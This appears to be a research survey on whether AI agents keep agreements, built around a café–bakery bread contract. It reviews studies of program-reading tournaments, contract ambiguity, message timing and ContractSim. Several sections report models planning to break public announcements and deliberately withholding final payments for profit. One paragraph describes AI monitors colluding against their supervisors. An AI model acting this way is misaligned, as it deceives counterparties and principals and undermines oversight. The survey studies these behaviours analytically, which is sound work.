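Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took from each other even though each could read exactly what the other intended. The coalition takes from anyone who is generous to selfish players, so it takes from Generous. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an innocent player like Generous, so it takes from the coalition, and the coalition takes from Chivalry in return. Both shared with Mirror and took from Selfish, but they disagreed about how to treat Generous. Reading each other's rules revealed this disagreement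 but did not settle it.

The ranking depends on the strategies Glass entered. For any strategy, somebody could write another that recognises its text and singles it out for bad treatment. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. If players valued every unit of money equally, sharing 60 would be worth no more in total than taking it, so there would be no gain from cooperating. The bread contract doesn't have this problem because the café values the bread more than it costs the bakery to make.

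### Why "share if they would share with me" has two readings

When two Mirrors meet, their plain-English instructions lead to the same regress. The instructions are consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. Following them for longer does not settle which to choose, because each step only leads back to what the other player will do.

Löb's theorem settles the question for FairBot, and a small chance of cooperating without looking at its opponent settles it for Oesterheld's program. Mirror's text contains nothing similar, so the model applying it has to choose, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing. Glass reproduces the model's reasoning from a match between Mirror and Universalizability, in which it had to work out how copies of Mirror would treat each other. The model compared Mirror to tit for tat and concluded that reciprocal strategies cooperate. Glass argues that the strategy's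 author probably intended this reading, since a reciprocity rule that led to mutual taking would punish the players it was meant to reward.

That is a sensible way to read Mirror, but it makes cooperation depend on the interpreter as well as the text. Two other models gave the same answer as Claude Opus 4.6 in all but two or three of the 81 decisions, but a café with €250 at stake should still remove the ambiguity. It could write "I will pay unless your rule would have you keep my money without delivering" and state that two such rules count as agreeing to perform. Chivalry avoids the problem differently, because it depends on how the recipient would treat a player that always shares, and that player's decision doesn't depend on anyone else's.

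### Whether the published rule is the one that acts

So far, the café has been able to assume that the bakery's agent follows its published rule. Duclaux and colleagues consider what happens when each side can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. They prove that, unless the players choose their programs at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the bread game, that means both cheat. Learning more about the bakery's agent doesn't help the café if an agent that keeps the money would look exactly the same.

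Testing the agent first has a similar weakness. The café could place a few trial orders, but an agent that can tell a trial from a real order could deliver only in the trials. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter cheating only when the agent cannot distinguish them from the real situation.

Remote attestation, which the Airlock uses to show which software is running, can close part of this gap. It would have to cover the agent's instructions as well as its model, and it would have to last until Friday, because otherwise the bakery could change the instructions after the café had paid. Even if the café knew which model and instructions the bakery was using, it could not tell what the agent would do just by reading them, as it can with a one-sentence rule.

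Glass's game avoids the gap because the interpreter applies the published text directly, so no separate agent can depart from it. Glass likens the interpreter to a mediator with no strategy of its own. For the bread contract to work this way, the bakery would have to let the interpreter decide whether to deliver, and someone would still have to make sure that the bakery carried out the decision.

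### What disclosure gives away

A published rule may reveal more than its owner wants. If the café's instructions allow its agent to pay up to €280, a bakery that reads them will ask for €280. The café could publish only the part of the rule about keeping the contract, but even that can be sensitive. If the bakery's rule is to break the contract and pay compensation whenever a hotel offers more than €350, every hotel that reads it will know to bid just over €350.

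Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, describe the same problem among human negotiators. Both sides gain when one discloses useful information, but only that side risks exploitation. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while the price is still being negotiated. Once the price is fixed, the deadline is much less useful to the seller, and mentioning it may help both sides agree on a quick transfer.

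Yang and Nyarko tested whether a confidential intermediary could use this. In January 2026, they had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain through text messages. In half of the conditions, the deal they reached was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. It left the price unchanged in all but two cases and added terms the parties had mostly omitted, such as when to close the sale and who would handle the transfer. People who had used the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those who had not. Part of that difference may come from the attention people received in an interview, because the comparison group was not interviewed.

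An intermediary for AI negotiators could similarly read both agents' rules in confidence and tell each side only whether the other would keep the agreement if it did. The study gives some reason to think people would accept such an arrangement, but it did not test the most important parts. The model never had to predict whether anyone would keep a promise, and nobody checked whether the parties carried out the terms it proposed. Each side would also have to trust whoever runs the intermediary not to leak what it reads.

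### Rivals who read each other's rules

Cooperation between two parties can harm a third. If two bakeries each promise to match any lower price the other offers, neither can win business by undercutting the other, though customers may welcome the promise. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives such clauses as an example of an efficient conditional commitment, since in standard pricing models they make it best for every seller to charge the monopoly price. That outcome is efficient only for the sellers. Pricing agents that could read each other's rules could reach the same result without announcing anything to customers.

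Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with collusion against the people who supervise AI systems. Some safety methods have one AI agent check another's work and report any problems. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both would do better by staying silent, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Their cooperation is then what the supervisor wants to prevent, and the greater transparency that produced cooperation in the simulations would help them collude. The experiments used small programs, so it is still unknown whether language models respond to transparency in the same way.

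Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat transparency as something a designer should control. A marketplace could let the café's agent read the bakery's rule about deliveries while hiding each bakery's pricing rule from its competitors. This would be hard to enforce if any customer could ask to see a rule, because a rival bakery could place an order and then ask to see the pricing rule.

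## Whether the parties understand an agreement in the same way

A published rule or a signed contract helps the café only if its agent interprets the text the way the bakery's agent will apply it. Suppose that in week two, the café's €250 leaves its account at 11:50 am on Monday and reaches the bakery on Tuesday. On Friday the bakery delivers 60 loaves and 40 baguettes. The delivery includes no rye bread, although the bakery's agent had written a few days earlier, while the agents were discussing the café's menu, that there would be some this week.

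The agents may disagree about what a word covers, such as whether a baguette is a loaf. They may also disagree about whether the café paid by noon, and so whether the bakery owed any bread, or about whether the remark about rye bread was a promise. Any of these disagreements can leave the café without the bread it expected, even if both agents are honest.

### What a word covers

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings. "Fresh bread" can mean bread baked that day or bread that has never been frozen. A vague term has one meaning with no precise boundary. "A large loaf" refers to size, but no exact weight makes a loaf large.

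People can ask what such a term means or debate it, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a language model tends to pick one meaning and present it as the answer, a tendency they call ambiguity collapse. If the two agents' models pick different meanings, the café and the bakery will go on using the same word, believing they agree. A model may also settle a term that the parties left open on purpose. Diplomats draft open clauses so that states with different aims can sign the same text, and the café and the bakery might likewise accept "reasonable notice" because neither would accept a fixed number of hours. An agent that turns this phrase into 48 hours could lose the deal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give examples but did not run an experiment, and they accept that a model must often choose one meaning to be useful.

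In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) measured how stable such choices are. They used 138 invented insurance disputes that depend on the ordinary meaning of a word. In one, a policy covers car "accessories", and an accident damages the driver's satellite navigation system. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered each loss, phrasing the question in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the model agreed that the policy did not cover the loss, and some offered two options. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine versions.

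That result is too harsh as a guide to current AI negotiators. The models are old, and many were small. The researchers took each verdict from the first word of the answer, so the models could not reason beforehand. Four of the phrasings produced two thirds of the inconsistent answers, and three of those four contained negations or a request to disagree. Even without those four, though, the models were unanimous on only a third of the items. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, reached the same verdict in at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the 138 disputes.

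A contract should mean what its owners think it means, so it also matters whether models read it as people do. Purushothama and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with judgments on the same disputes from more than 1,300 people. After calibration, GPT-4's answers to the plain yes-or-no question matched the majority in 83% of cases, while always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. In one dispute, the policy covered damage from a sudden "flow of water", and the loss came from a cracked bathtub full of paint. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people did.

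Newer models probably interpret contracts more consistently, but each side can still choose its own question. The bakery's agent could ask a model whether it agrees that baguettes are loaves, while the café's agent asks whether the contract excludes them. Each might get the answer it wants and cite it. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". The two sides could prevent it by agreeing in advance on both the model and the exact question, as the parties to the travel contract did for hotel ratings.

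### Where models agree

Glass found much closer agreement in the tournament of plain-English strategies, where a language model reads two players' texts and decides whether one shares with the other. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each judged the same 81 cases. Each pair of models agreed on 93.8% to 97.5% of the cases, and all three agreed on 76. Two models that decided at random, but chose sharing as often as these did, would have agreed on about 56%.

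All five disputed cases were borderline. For example, the models differed over whether a strategy that responds to its opponent counts as "reciprocal", and over whether two kind strategies were so generous to selfish players that they deserved punishment from the Cooperation coalition.

The tournament result overstates how consistently the models interpret agreements. Eighteen of the 81 decisions came from Generous and Selfish, whose rules ignore the other player and leave nothing to interpret. All three models agreed on 58 of the other 63 (92%). The disagreements clustered in rules that require a judgment about the other player's character. The models disagreed on two of nine decisions for Cooperation coalition and two of nine for Conditional cooperator. A clause such as "reasonable notice" is closer to these rules than to "always share".

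The texts were also short, at most 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), and the players had good reason to write them clearly. A player that others misread as selfish loses about five times what it would give up by sharing with someone. The bakery, by contrast, may profit from an unclear word in its contract. The three models also read the texts as neutral judges with the same instructions. Two agents that each want the best result for their owners would find it harder to agree on the meaning of a long contract with several amendments.

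A model may also fail to interpret a text. Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked eight of the cases, all involving the harmless Chivalry strategy, which they wrongly flagged as a cybersecurity risk. Claude Opus 4.8 decided those cases instead. Parties that name an interpreter model in their contract should therefore also name a substitute.

Models agree much less often when a rule is more open to interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which several judge models applied rules that Anthropic had written to guide its own models. The judges disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. A model can work out from two texts whether one player would share with another, but it has to use its own values to judge what benefits humanity. Most of the bread contract resembles the easier task, but "bread of the usual quality" does not.

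Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that they would still worry if every model gave the same reading, because unanimity can hide other reasonable readings. A shared reading would prevent a dispute between the café's and the bakery's agents, but if both agents run on the same model, both may accept baguettes as loaves when the café's owner expects sandwich bread.

### Whether the condition has been met

Agents that interpret an agreement the same way can still disagree about what has happened if a message is late. For example, the café might pay into an escrow account on time, but the notice of payment might take two days to reach the bakery.

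| Time | Event | What the café's agent concludes | What the bakery's agent concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 11:50 | The café pays into escrow | The bakery owes bread on Friday | The café has not paid yet |
| Monday, noon | The deadline for payment passes | The bakery owes bread on Friday | The offer has expired, so it owes nothing |
| Wednesday | The notice reaches the bakery | The bakery owes bread on Friday | It owes bread on Friday |

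If the notice never arrives, the bakery bakes nothing. The café's agent then records a breach and the bakery's agent records that its customer failed to pay, although both have reasoned correctly from the messages they have.

Chopra and Singh developed the idea of commitment alignment to describe this problem, and King and colleagues built their system, Tosca, on it. A commitment is aligned if, whenever the creditor can infer from its messages that the debtor owes something, the debtor can infer the same from its own. The reverse is not required, because trouble arises when the creditor expects something that the debtor does not know it owes. While the bakery's offer is still on its way to the café, only the bakery knows it is committed, but this does no harm because the café is not yet relying on the offer.

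Tosca produces its forwarding messages from a list of the messages the parties can already send and a formal statement of their commitments. It uses these to work out which facts might not reach a debtor. In the escrow case, the café sends the bakery a copy of its payment record. The escrow service is also a debtor, because it must release the money once the bakery has delivered. It needs to know about the delivery, and the bakery or its haulier can forward that information.

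King and colleagues prove that following the expanded set of messages moves the parties towards alignment, and that the added messages introduce no deadlocks or contradictions if the original set had none. Alignment can still come too late to be useful. If the notice arrives on Friday morning, the two records match but the bakery has no time to bake.

A small change to the contract would reduce the risk. The bakery could owe bread only if it has acknowledged the payment by Monday noon, so that it would always know when it owes bread. The café would then bear any loss from a delayed notice, and it would need some protection against a bakery that refuses to acknowledge a payment it has received.

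Tosca also assumes that every message has a fixed meaning. If the café's agent writes "the money side is sorted", somebody must decide whether that counts as notice of payment.

### Whether a statement binds

The bakery's agent may have meant its remark about rye bread as a forecast, while the café's agent took it as a promise and printed a new menu. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how language models treat such announcements when nothing enforces them. The same agents met repeatedly and could see who had done what, unlike in tests of one-off promises.

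Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would announce and what it would do. The agents then announced their intended actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements, and finally chose their actions. Afterwards they saw everyone's choices and rated how much they trusted one another. Each agent was shown its own ratings again before planning the next round. The researchers ran 126 conditions 20 times each. All five agents used the same model in 18 conditions, and the other 108 mixed two models.

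The table gives results for groups that used a single model. The first number in each cell is the share of announcements that the agents broke. The number in brackets is the share of those breaches that already appeared in the private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: diners split the bill equally | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
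| El Farol Bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: too large a total catch leaves everyone with nothing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: one player must give up a reward or all the others lose | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods: players pay into a shared pot | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
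| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was generally honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link and broke most of them in Volunteer's Dilemma. About 79% of the breaches across the 18 groups were already in the private plan.

A planned breach suggests that the agent regarded its announcement as cheap talk from the start. An unplanned one may be a reaction to what the others announced, which could explain why GPT-5.2 planned so few of its breaches in Volunteer's Dilemma. These are inferences from text, and a model's written plan may not reflect what produced its choice. The instructions may also have encouraged planned breaches. Each agent was instructed to maximise its outcome and was asked separately what it would do and what it would say, which could suggest that the two may differ.

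Agents sometimes broke an announcement without hurting anyone. In Diner's Dilemma, each of five diners orders a cheap or an expensive meal, and they split the bill equally. An expensive meal adds $5 of enjoyment and $6 to the bill, but the diner who orders it pays only $1.20 of that. Each diner therefore gains by ordering the expensive meal, yet everyone gets $2 if all order it and $3 if all order the cheap one. Groups of Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They earned an average of $2.99 but rated their trust in one another at 1.07 out of 5. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they ordered expensive meals and earned $2.

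Agents could also become more honest without cooperating more. In the first round of the same game, every Claude agent broke its announcement. From the second round on, most Claude agents announced the expensive meal and ordered it, so the breach rate fell to 6% in the second round and stayed below 30% after that. Their payoff remained at $2. A café that still got no bread from such a partner would see a large improvement if it counted only broken promises.

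The largest losses in Diner's Dilemma came when Shi and colleagues mixed models within a group. The table shows the average payoff per round for a lone agent grouped with four agents that used another model. The first figure is for groups where the lone agent announced first, and the second is for groups where it announced last.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
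|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 / 0.23 | 2.37 / 2.68 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 / −0.10 | 2.62 / 2.67 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 / 6.31 | 2.60 / 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 / 5.54 | 1.95 / 1.98 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues attribute them to how the models interpret announcements. Llama treats announcements as commitments, so it orders the cheap meal when the others say they will. GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding and order the expensive meal anyway. Llama did even worse when it announced last, despite having more information about what the others had said, which fits this explanation.

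Other results fit this explanation less well. Groups of only Llama agents ordered cheap meals although every agent had announced an expensive one, so Llama may prefer the cheap meal whatever anyone says. When one Llama agent played with Claude agents, its choice matched their announcements about 55% of the time, while their choices matched its announcement 71% to 80% of the time, the reverse of what the explanation would predict. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents came out ahead by 2.85 a round.

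The size of a payoff gap is also weak evidence of exploitation. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in El Farol as minimal, but their full results show a lone Claude agent earning 7.36 to 8.51 more per round than the four Llama agents it played with. The Llama agents almost always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home, so Claude had the bar to itself and took nothing from them.

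The losses are well established for these models and games, whatever their cause. A bakery whose agent works well with copies of itself could still lose money to an agent from another developer. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether explicit instructions about what an announcement means would remove the gaps. In the bread contract, the instruction could be that only a signed amendment binds either side, which would settle the question of the rye bread.

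### Promises in a small shared language

Giving promises a distinct form makes them hard to confuse with conversation. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GenCoord* with pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft, each of which knew something the other needed. For example, one agent might see an order for a crafting table, while only the other knew which of them should build it. The first agent therefore had to find out whether to hand over wooden planks or a finished table.

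Each proposal in GenCoord uses a compact artificial language to list the steps the proposer will take and the steps it asks its partner to take. The partner can accept, reject or make a counteroffer. A program checks that the two sides' steps fit together, including who hands over which items and how many. If they fit, the program creates two commitments. The sender of the items must deliver them unconditionally, and the receiver must do the remaining work once the software has verified the delivery. The delay in the escrow example could not cause a dispute here, because the receiver's duty begins with an event that the software records for both sides.

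Small agents with 0.8 billion parameters, trained to use this language, completed as many tasks as similar agents that communicated in free-form text. They reached a commitment 68.2% faster at the median and sent 92.8% less text. When Zhu and colleagues put the same fields into a conventional data format with full labels, the messages were almost as long and slow as free-form ones, so the speed came mainly from shorter messages. With a much larger DeepSeek model, both methods completed nearly all tasks, but free-form dialogue used 2.8 times as many output tokens.

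These results show that a shared language can help agents reach agreement with less effort. They give little evidence that it prevents misunderstandings, since agents using free-form language succeeded just as often. The agents also had a common goal, so neither gained from an unclear proposal. Minecraft defines what a plank is, so they could not disagree over whether an item was one. The café and the bakery would have to define a loaf themselves before such a language could help them.

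Zhu and colleagues also check separately whether the agents carried out their commitment and whether doing so completed the original task. Two agents may fully agree on the wrong job, such as delivering planks to a partner that should have received a finished table.

### Contracts in code and in prose

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared formal and natural-language contracts between self-interested agents. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. A player that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player that doesn't reach it scores nothing. On many boards, at least one player needs the other's chips. During the game, players can promise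 to use their own chips for each other's steps, but they can break these promises.

Before play, the agents could negotiate a binding contract in one of three forms. The first was a coded list of squares. A judge model summarised which squares each player would pay for, both players had to confirm the summary, and the software then moved the chips automatically. The second was in natural language, with the same kind of terms but no summary. The judge instead reread the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the contract covered it. In the third, also in code, each player promised the other some points for reaching the corner. Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards.

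| Form of contract | Negotiations that ended in a contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both reached the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77% | 60% |
| Coded points for finishing | 92% | 78% | 62% |
| Coded list of squares | 80% | 89% | 79% |
| Natural language | 87% | 75% | 57% |

The agents accepted natural-language contracts more often than coded lists but did worse with the natural-language ones. The difference in results was largest on boards where each player needed exactly two chips from the other. Both players reached the corner in 79% of these games with a coded list, 61% without a contract and 46% with a natural-language contract.

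Misreading by the judge does not seem to have caused this. The judge made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, each time confusing a square with a neighbouring one. That count leaves out any moves the judge wrongly refused, but the agents used about 2.6 covered squares per game under both forms.

The two agents needed four chips in total, so they still had to make side deals. They proposed 1.4 side deals per game with natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 with coded lists. When an agent declined a side deal, it cited the existing contract 94% of the time with natural language and 74% with code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on natural-language contracts. The agents apparently understood what the contract covered but didn't realize how much it left out.

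The average also doesn't show how much the effect differed between models. Natural-language contracts hurt the three models that had cooperated best without a contract and helped the three that had cooperated worst. With Llama 4 Maverick, the share of games in which both players finished fell from 95% to 62%, while with Qwen-3-235B it rose from 44% to 65%. A contract may replace informal cooperation that was already working. These were mostly small or old models, and all but one played each board only once per contract form, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

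It is also unclear how much of the coded list's advantage came from the code, because only the coded forms gave the players a short summary to check and confirm. A plain-English summary might have exposed the missing squares just as well, and the need to confirm may explain why fewer negotiations over coded lists ended in a contract. For the café and the bakery, an easy precaution would be to have each agent restate the final terms and confirm the other's version.

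The form of the contract also affected what the agents agreed to. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of the points contracts gave all the promised points to one side, while 49% of the coded lists covered an equal number of squares for each player.

A confirmed summary can fail to reveal a false belief that both parties share. In one published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, neither player could finish the board alone, but one agent claimed that it could. The other accepted the claim, although its instructions contained the correct information, and agreed to pay for an extra square. Both agents understood the terms in the same way, but one paid too much because both believed the false claim.

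## Whether agents break agreements by choice or because they cannot keep them

Suppose that in week three the café pays and no bread arrives. The bakery's agent may have sold the loaves to a hotel for a better price, or it may have meant to deliver but ordered too little flour. A penalty or an escrow account might have prevented the sale to the hotel, but neither would have fixed the flour shortage. To deal with shortages, the parties need terms that allow for them, and the bakery needs an agent with better planning or tools.

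Penalties can still reduce incompetence indirectly, because an owner who keeps paying them has a reason to buy a better agent. But penalties also drive away honest bakeries that cannot avoid the occasional failure. So how much the café should rely on them depends on why agents fail. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this, from a simulation called ContractSim.

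### Contracts that were hard to keep from the start

In the main version of ContractSim, a customer hires a caterer to supply pizza, pasta and soup over eleven weeks. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients, cooks and delivers in the five weeks between. Its six variants differ in how much depends on luck, how much money the caterer starts with and how much the customer values the food. In the most uncertain variants, ingredient prices change every round, up to half of an order may go missing, leftovers can spoil, and only the caterer knows the odds.

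The two agents negotiate in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. Their contract must state every price, delivery and payment, and they can add any other terms. Once the customer accepts, the agents cannot communicate again, so they can't renegotiate.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing, three times in each variant. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract. Sajja and colleagues had a model translate each contract into a formal test of compliance and checked the translations by hand. They calculated the probability that two competent agents who both tried to keep the contract would succeed. The average was 90.0%, so about one contract in ten would fail without either agent cheating. Only 77.4% of the contracts reached the 95% probability of success that the researchers' definition of compliance requires.

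In 15.1% of contracts, at least one side could expect to end up worse off than with no contract. Uncertainty caused most of these bad deals. In one of the two most uncertain variants, only three of the nine pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that opened with ambitious demands and gradually lowered them found such contracts in that variant, although it also kept its private information to itself.

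None of the contracts contained a contingency clause. The caterer could have asked for the right to replace a missing pizza with two portions of pasta, to make up a shortfall in the next round, or to accept a lower payment for it. In the bread contract, a clause allowing delivery on Saturday raised the chance of full compliance from about 88% to 98%. When Sajja and colleagues advised the agents to consider contingency clauses, the agents added them, but the contracts became hardly any easier to keep. The best contingent contracts the researchers could find gave both sides more at the same level of reliability. It is unclear why the agents missed these better clauses.

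### Who breached, and when

To study how agents carry out contracts, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts themselves, gave them to fresh agents, and told the agents that they had negotiated the terms. Each agent then played the customer or the caterer against the programs described earlier: a complier, a conditional complier that stops once it sees a breach, and an exploiter that never pays or delivers. The total of 4,860 games includes those the programs played against each other.

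The table shows how often each agent breached first when its counterparty was the conditional complier.

| Agent | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |
| Conditional complier (program) | 0% | 2.8% |

No model was the most reliable in both roles. Claude Opus 5 was the most reliable customer and the least reliable supplier, so a café and a bakery that each wanted an honest agent might choose different models.

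GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until it had received all the food and then withheld the last payment. Before any breach by the caterer, it met its obligations in 83% of payment weeks, about the rate expected of a customer that skips one payment in six. All three models rarely breached early. Against the exploiting caterer, they could breach first only on the first payment or two, and they did so in less than 4% of games.

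Withholding payment was profitable. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol ended up with $22 more on average than the conditional complier did. The contracts were worth about $144 to the conditional complier, compared with no deal, so breaching added nearly 16% to the value of the contract.

The models were much harder to exploit. When the other side breached first, the models stopped performing in at least 89.5% of games, and usually in all of them. Claude Opus 5 was sometimes slow to react. As a caterer with a customer that never paid, it lost an average of $19.60 before it stopped. Even so, agents that recognise the other side's breach this reliably probably understand their own obligations too.

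### Whether the contracts were too difficult

If difficulty caused the breaches, agents should breach less often when a contract is easier to keep. Sajja and colleagues varied the estimated chance of keeping a contract from about 55% to 95% and found that the models breached at similar rates. Adding contingency clauses did not reduce breaches much either.

This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the main games all drew their random events from the same seed, and those events seem to have been favorable. As a caterer, the conditional complier kept its side of 97.2% of the contracts, although many of them should have failed far more than 2.8% of the time. A contract that should have been difficult to keep may therefore have been easy in the game the models played.

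The program's success is better evidence that agents break agreements by choice. It faced the same contracts under similar conditions and kept nearly all of them, so a capable model could have done the same. The case is simpler for customers, who only had to hand over money they already had, which the program did every time.

Sajja and colleagues also retold the most uncertain catering game as a story about a hotel hiring cleaners and as one about a start-up renting computing power. The rules and odds stayed the same, but the sums of money were 100 times larger for the hotel and 1,000 times larger for the start-up. The table shows how often each model breached first, averaged over both roles and all three counterparties.

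| Agent | Catering | Hotel cleaning | AI hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0% | 43.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24.2% | 22.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.0% | 63.1% | 70.2% |

Sajja and colleagues use these results to show that breach is common in every setting. An agent that breached only when it could not comply should have breached about equally often in all three settings, but two of the models breached more as the sums grew. The story changed along with the sums, so either could have caused the increase.

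### Deliberate breaches and bungled ones

The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence of whether they chose to break the agreement. Sajja and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read what each agent wrote in the week of its first breach against the conditional complier and give the breach one of three labels. A breach counted as deliberate if the agent knowingly fell short for profit. It counted as a planning failure if the agent intended to comply but ran out of ingredients or cash, or if its action did not match its plan. The third label was for agents that had misread the contract and thought they were complying.

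| Agent and role | Breaches classified | Deliberate | Planning failure | Misread terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 48 | 89.6% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 80 | 96.3% | 0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 99 | 94.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, supplier | 75 | 89.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, supplier | 29 | 27.6% | 65.5% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, supplier | 44 | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

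Averaged over the three models, 93.6% of the customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the suppliers'. The suppliers' average gives Gemini's 29 breaches as much weight as Claude's 75. If every classified breach counts equally, about two thirds of the suppliers' breaches were deliberate.

The differences between suppliers matter more than the average. Claude Opus 5 breached often, nearly always on purpose, and earned $5 more than the conditional complier. Gemini 3.6 Flash breached less often, mostly by mistake, and earned $8 less than the complier. A bakery that uses Claude therefore needs an incentive to keep its agreements, while one that uses Gemini needs help managing its stock.

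These labels are provisional. GPT-5.6 Sol left no usable reasoning for 63 of its 162 breaches as a customer. A single model assigned the labels in one pass, and what an agent writes before acting may not be what caused the action. The categories can also overlap, as when a caterer chooses to buy too few ingredients to save money and then cannot deliver.

Some contracts made a deliberate breach very tempting. One that Sajja and colleagues reproduce pays the caterer $180 for five equal deliveries, in instalments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. By the time the fourth delivery is due, the caterer has received $173. Only $7 is still to come, and the ingredients for each delivery cost at least $16 unless the caterer has some left over. A caterer that cares only about profit will therefore stop after the third delivery. A Claude Opus 5 caterer whose reasoning Sajja and colleagues published similarly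 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped.

They had searched for terms that gave the two sides the largest total benefit if both complied, so the search did not rule out such schedules. The suppliers' breach rates may therefore be higher than under ordinary commercial terms. A contract that paid for each delivery separately would reduce the gain from any one breach, but an agent would still have a reason to skip the last step, as in week four of the bread contract.

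### Telling agents not to breach

In further games against the conditional complier, Sajja and colleagues added one instruction at a time. Two instructions had the largest effects, reducing breach rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%. In one, they told the agent to "avoid unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead so that nothing would force it to. In the other, they told the agent that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same counterparty if it breached. Advice to plan ahead and consider several possible outcomes, with no mention of breach, made no significant difference.

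This pattern also suggests that most breaches were by choice, since planning advice should have helped agents that were trying to comply and failing. The test is imperfect because the ban on breaching also included planning advice.

Agents earned less when they complied. When Sajja and colleagues both imposed the ban and told the agents that dealings would be repeated, suppliers earned far less than the conditional complier. Customers' payoffs only fell towards the conditional complier's, so they mainly lost what they had gained by breaching. As a customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash still earned more than the conditional complier, but only because it continued to breach.

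Honesty alone cannot explain the suppliers' losses, because the program was also honest and made an average profit of $49. The models apparently spent more than the program did to keep their contracts, perhaps because they bought more spare ingredients than they needed. An owner who tells an agent to keep its contracts may then discover that it plans poorly, a weakness its breaches had partly hidden.

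### The instruction to maximise profit

One objection is that these agents did what their principals asked. The caterer was told that its "priority is maximizing your profit", with profit defined as the customer's payments minus the cost of ingredients. The customer was told to maximise the value of its food plus its remaining money. Neither agent's instructions mentioned courts, reputation or whether a breach was acceptable. An agent that withholds the last payment under such instructions is obeying them, and whoever wrote them arguably made the choice.

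The objection is partly right. A real caterer could sue for the last payment or warn other caterers about the customer, and an agent that knew this might have paid. The agents also had no part in negotiating the contracts. The 90% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore may not hold for agents in ordinary business use.

But the instruction does not explain why, when playing the customer, one model breached in 27% of games and another in 90%. The models resolved the conflict between the contract and the profit target differently, and adding one sentence was enough to change how they resolved it. Many owners will probably tell an agent to get the best result and assume it will honour its contracts, but these experiments show that current models do not reliably infer that they should.

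### Promises that take no skill to keep

Some breaches are honest mistakes, because running a catering business is difficult. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested promises that an agent could keep just by choosing the action it had announced. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, each played one round of the six games described in the previous section, in groups of three to five. The prompt told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases.

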